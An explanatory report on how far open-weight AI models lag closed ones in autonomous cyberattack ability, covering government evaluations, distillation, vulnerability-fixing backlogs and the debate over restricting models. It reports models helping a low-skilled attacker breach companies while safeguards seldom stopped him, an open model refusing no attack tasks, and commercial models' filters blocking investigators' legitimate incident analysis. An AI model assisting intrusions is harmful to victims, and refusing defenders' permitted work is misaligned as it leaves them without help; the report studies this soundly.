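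The open-weight models were also cheaper. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28. A full attempt at the long attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts of the open-weight models may charge more or less.

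AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected hospital.

The research group Epoch AI uses a different method, combining results from many tests into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies this method to GLM-5.3, a later model in the GLM series. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Open-weight models therefore seem to lag slightly more in cyberattacks than in most other work.

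### A shorter lag on a faster road

How much weaker the open-weight models are depends on the pace of progress as well as their lag in months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months.

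If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every d months, the leading models can handle tasks 2^(m/d) times as long as a model m months behind can. A lag of six to ten months at the older rate makes those tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long, and a lag of four to seven months at the newer rate makes them 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. So open-weight models may not have gained ground in ability, even though the lag in months has shrunk. The calculation is rough, and in spring 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved faster than either rate.

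Defenders and attackers may care about different measures of the gap between free and closed models. A criminal who wants to break into a poorly protected clinic cares about when a free model becomes good enough for that job, however far ahead the best closed model is by then.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

When AISI published its July estimate, nobody knew whether open-weight developers could match that spring's big improvements. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) soon published a test, run jointly with AISI, of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure those models' full ability.

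| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing exploits, 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leaders. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment was preliminary and used only a few tests.

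Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. A free equivalent for this kind of attack therefore arrived about five months after Mythos 5, which came out in June. That was slightly sooner than Anthropic had expected. In June, it thought other companies would need 6 to 12 months to match its Mythos models.

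The new networks are harder partly because they include up-to-date machines and real-time antivirus software. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, a difference of one could easily be luck. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost at about $42 per successful attack.

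AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the version Moonshot offers to the public. Kimi refused none of the tasks. For someone Anthropic won't approve, Kimi is therefore much more useful than the public version of Anthropic's model, which blocks most of this work.

The best closed models had advanced further by then. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, which has no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. If the usual lag holds, an open-weight model may do the same in the first half of 2027.

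### Why long attacks take longer to match

In the July tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but almost seven on the long attack. One reason is that small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 98 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, and that neither can recover from a failure. Over 32 steps, the first would complete the attack 52 per cent of the time and the second 19 per cent.

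Real models can retry a failed step, so the difference is usually smaller than this. But they also have to keep track of what they have found, recognise when a plan isn't working and choose another. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then got stuck. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

The difference in lag may also be partly an artifact of the tests, because AISI had only a few simulated networks and considers them weaker evidence than its 70 short tasks. If the difference is real, restrictions last longer for the most damaging abilities, such as taking over a whole hospital network, than for the separate skills that an experienced attacker could combine by hand.

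### Training on a stronger model's answers

Developers can catch up faster through distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. If the answers show the steps as well as the result, the weaker model learns from worked solutions that its developer would otherwise have had to find by expensive trial and error. Distillation does not require the stronger model's weights, so keeping that model on the provider's own computers is only a partial defence.

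Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5's answers, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 was good at most things but weak at exploits. Fable's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so anyone copying the model would collect plenty of answers about ordinary programming and very few about exploits. If this is right, the filters withhold dangerous skills from copies of the model as well as from its users.

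The idea is plausible but unproved. Kratsios's accusation is unconfirmed, and Kimi K3 might have failed at the hardest exploits simply because it was a weaker model. Any gap the filters left also didn't last long. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the later model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method is well suited to attacks because a computer can check whether an exploit worked. About three months after Kimi K3's release, its successor matched Mythos 5, although on different tests from the ones Kimi K3 had done badly on.

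### The lag in biology

These measurements can't be applied to biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. BioTIER measured whether models would answer risky questions, not how good their help was. A biology measure comparable to AISI's would have to test how much different models improve a person's actual laboratory work. Such tests are slow and expensive, whereas a computer can run a simulated break-in ten times overnight.

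The lag may also matter less in biology at first, because someone with a capable model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A model that is five months newer won't necessarily make a pathogen available five months sooner. But a lag like the one in cybersecurity would probably end long before new defences, such as vaccines, were ready.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

In cybersecurity, defenders have used the delay much more effectively to find flaws than to fix them. By 22 May 2026, six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open source projects. According to Aspen Digital, which relies on Anthropic's figures, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of them as real and serious. Anthropic had reported roughly 530 of these to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

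By November, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to the review that Poireault described. Since the earlier count, the number reported had grown almost tenfold and the number fixed almost threefold. The comparison is imperfect because the ledger may include less serious flaws, and maintainers may have fixed some without anyone updating it. The ledger also omits most of the flaws that large companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

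The delay in fixing flaws comes more from a shortage of people than from a lack of tools. Many open source projects depend on a few volunteers to check reports and write fixes, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Giving defenders a better model for finding flaws won't help much if it only adds to the reports waiting for those volunteers.

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, which makes the backlog somewhat less alarming than its size suggests. The security firm VulnCheck put that share at about 1.4 per cent in 2026, as the French technology site Clubic reported in November. If that held for the 4,866 unfixed flaws, attackers would use about 70 of them. But nobody knows in advance which 70, and AI may make it easy to write exploits for flaws that attackers would once have ignored.

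Choosing well which flaws to fix first can therefore achieve more than finding flaws faster. In the summer of 2026, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, told federal agencies to start with flaws that are exposed to the internet, already under attack, easy to exploit automatically or especially damaging. In July the government also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of flaws. Aspen Digital welcomes it but notes that the government has not explained how it will check fixes or help organisations that can't afford to install them.

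### A six-month lead, day by day

Suppose defenders get a restricted model six months, or 183 days, before attackers have an equivalent, and the model finds a flaw in software that the hospital uses. The table assumes that finding and confirming the flaw takes 30 days. It uses two figures for the time needed to write a fix, the 52-day average that Google's Project Zero recorded and the ten weeks that PHP2Shell took. It allows 43 days for installation, which is the median time organisations now take to deal fully with a flaw on CISA's list of flaws already under attack.

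| Stage | Ordinary flaw | Difficult flaw, like PHP2Shell | Ordinary flaw in a long queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Wait for a maintainer | 0 | 0 | 150 days |
| Write and release the fix | 52 days | 70 days | 52 days |
| Install it | 43 days | 43 days | 43 days |
| Total | 125 days | 143 days | 275 days |
| Compared with the six-month lead | 58 days to spare | 40 days to spare | 92 days late |

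A six-month lead is long enough to fix the first two flaws, but not the one in the queue. The result depends heavily on the length of the lead. With a four-month lead, the lower end of AISI's estimate, the fix for even the ordinary flaw comes about three days too late.

These totals are optimistic, because a median of 43 days means that half of all cases take longer. Organisations probably also fix flaws faster when criminals are already exploiting them than when nobody has yet. Some systems, perhaps including half of those exposed to PHP2Shell, never get a fix, so no realistic lead would be long enough for them.

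Releasing the fix also alerts attackers to the flaw. Aspen Digital cites a tracker, the Zero Day Clock, which puts the average time between a flaw's announcement and the first attack at less than a day. The most dangerous part of the hospital's 125 days is therefore the last 43, when the flaw is public but the hospital hasn't installed the fix. The lead helps here because, until it ends, attackers have to use weaker tools to turn the fix into an exploit.

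### Is a few months' delay worth its cost?

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that the delay is no longer worth trying to preserve. He describes a man in Ethiopia with limited skills who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models' safeguards flagged him only ten times and never stopped him for long. Uren thinks that by June 2026 the man could have done the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. He concludes that governments should stop trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors and concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack.

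Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack. Those models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the investigators ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Aspen Digital takes this as a warning that organisations need a capable model that is ready before an emergency and that no outside company can switch off. It argues that the US government has put too much effort into restricting models and too little into helping hospitals, water companies and others defend themselves.

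Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believes that open systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If attackers and defenders get a new tool on the same day, the attackers will usually make good use of it first. This is the best argument for delay, which gives slow defenders a head start.

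Uren's evidence is strongest for ordinary crime. The attacks he describes needed only models that were already half a year old, so restricting newer ones would not have prevented them. His evidence is weaker for the most advanced attacks. In December 2026, no open-weight model was known to have solved Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved every time. The restrictions on OpenAI's strongest models were therefore still keeping an important capability from attackers, even though the restrictions on Mythos 5 had lost much of their value a month earlier.

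He also imagines everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, but that is further away than the lag suggests. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A determined criminal can rent suitable machines or pay for Moonshot's own service, but both cost money and leave records. These obstacles will shrink as smaller models improve.

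Delaying criminals' access to a new capability has some value even if defenders don't use the extra time. If the capability would cause the same amount of damage every month, a five-month delay prevents five months of damage. But filters also block legitimate work, some defenders can't get access, and the checks cost money to run. Nobody has measured the benefits or the drawbacks well enough to say which are larger.

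Once an open-weight equivalent appears, a restriction burdens honest users almost as much as before but keeps far less from criminals. Anthropic already takes other companies' models into account when it classifies requests to find flaws. A provider that did the same for exploits would have had reason in November 2026 to loosen its filters, but only for the kinds of attack that Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry out.
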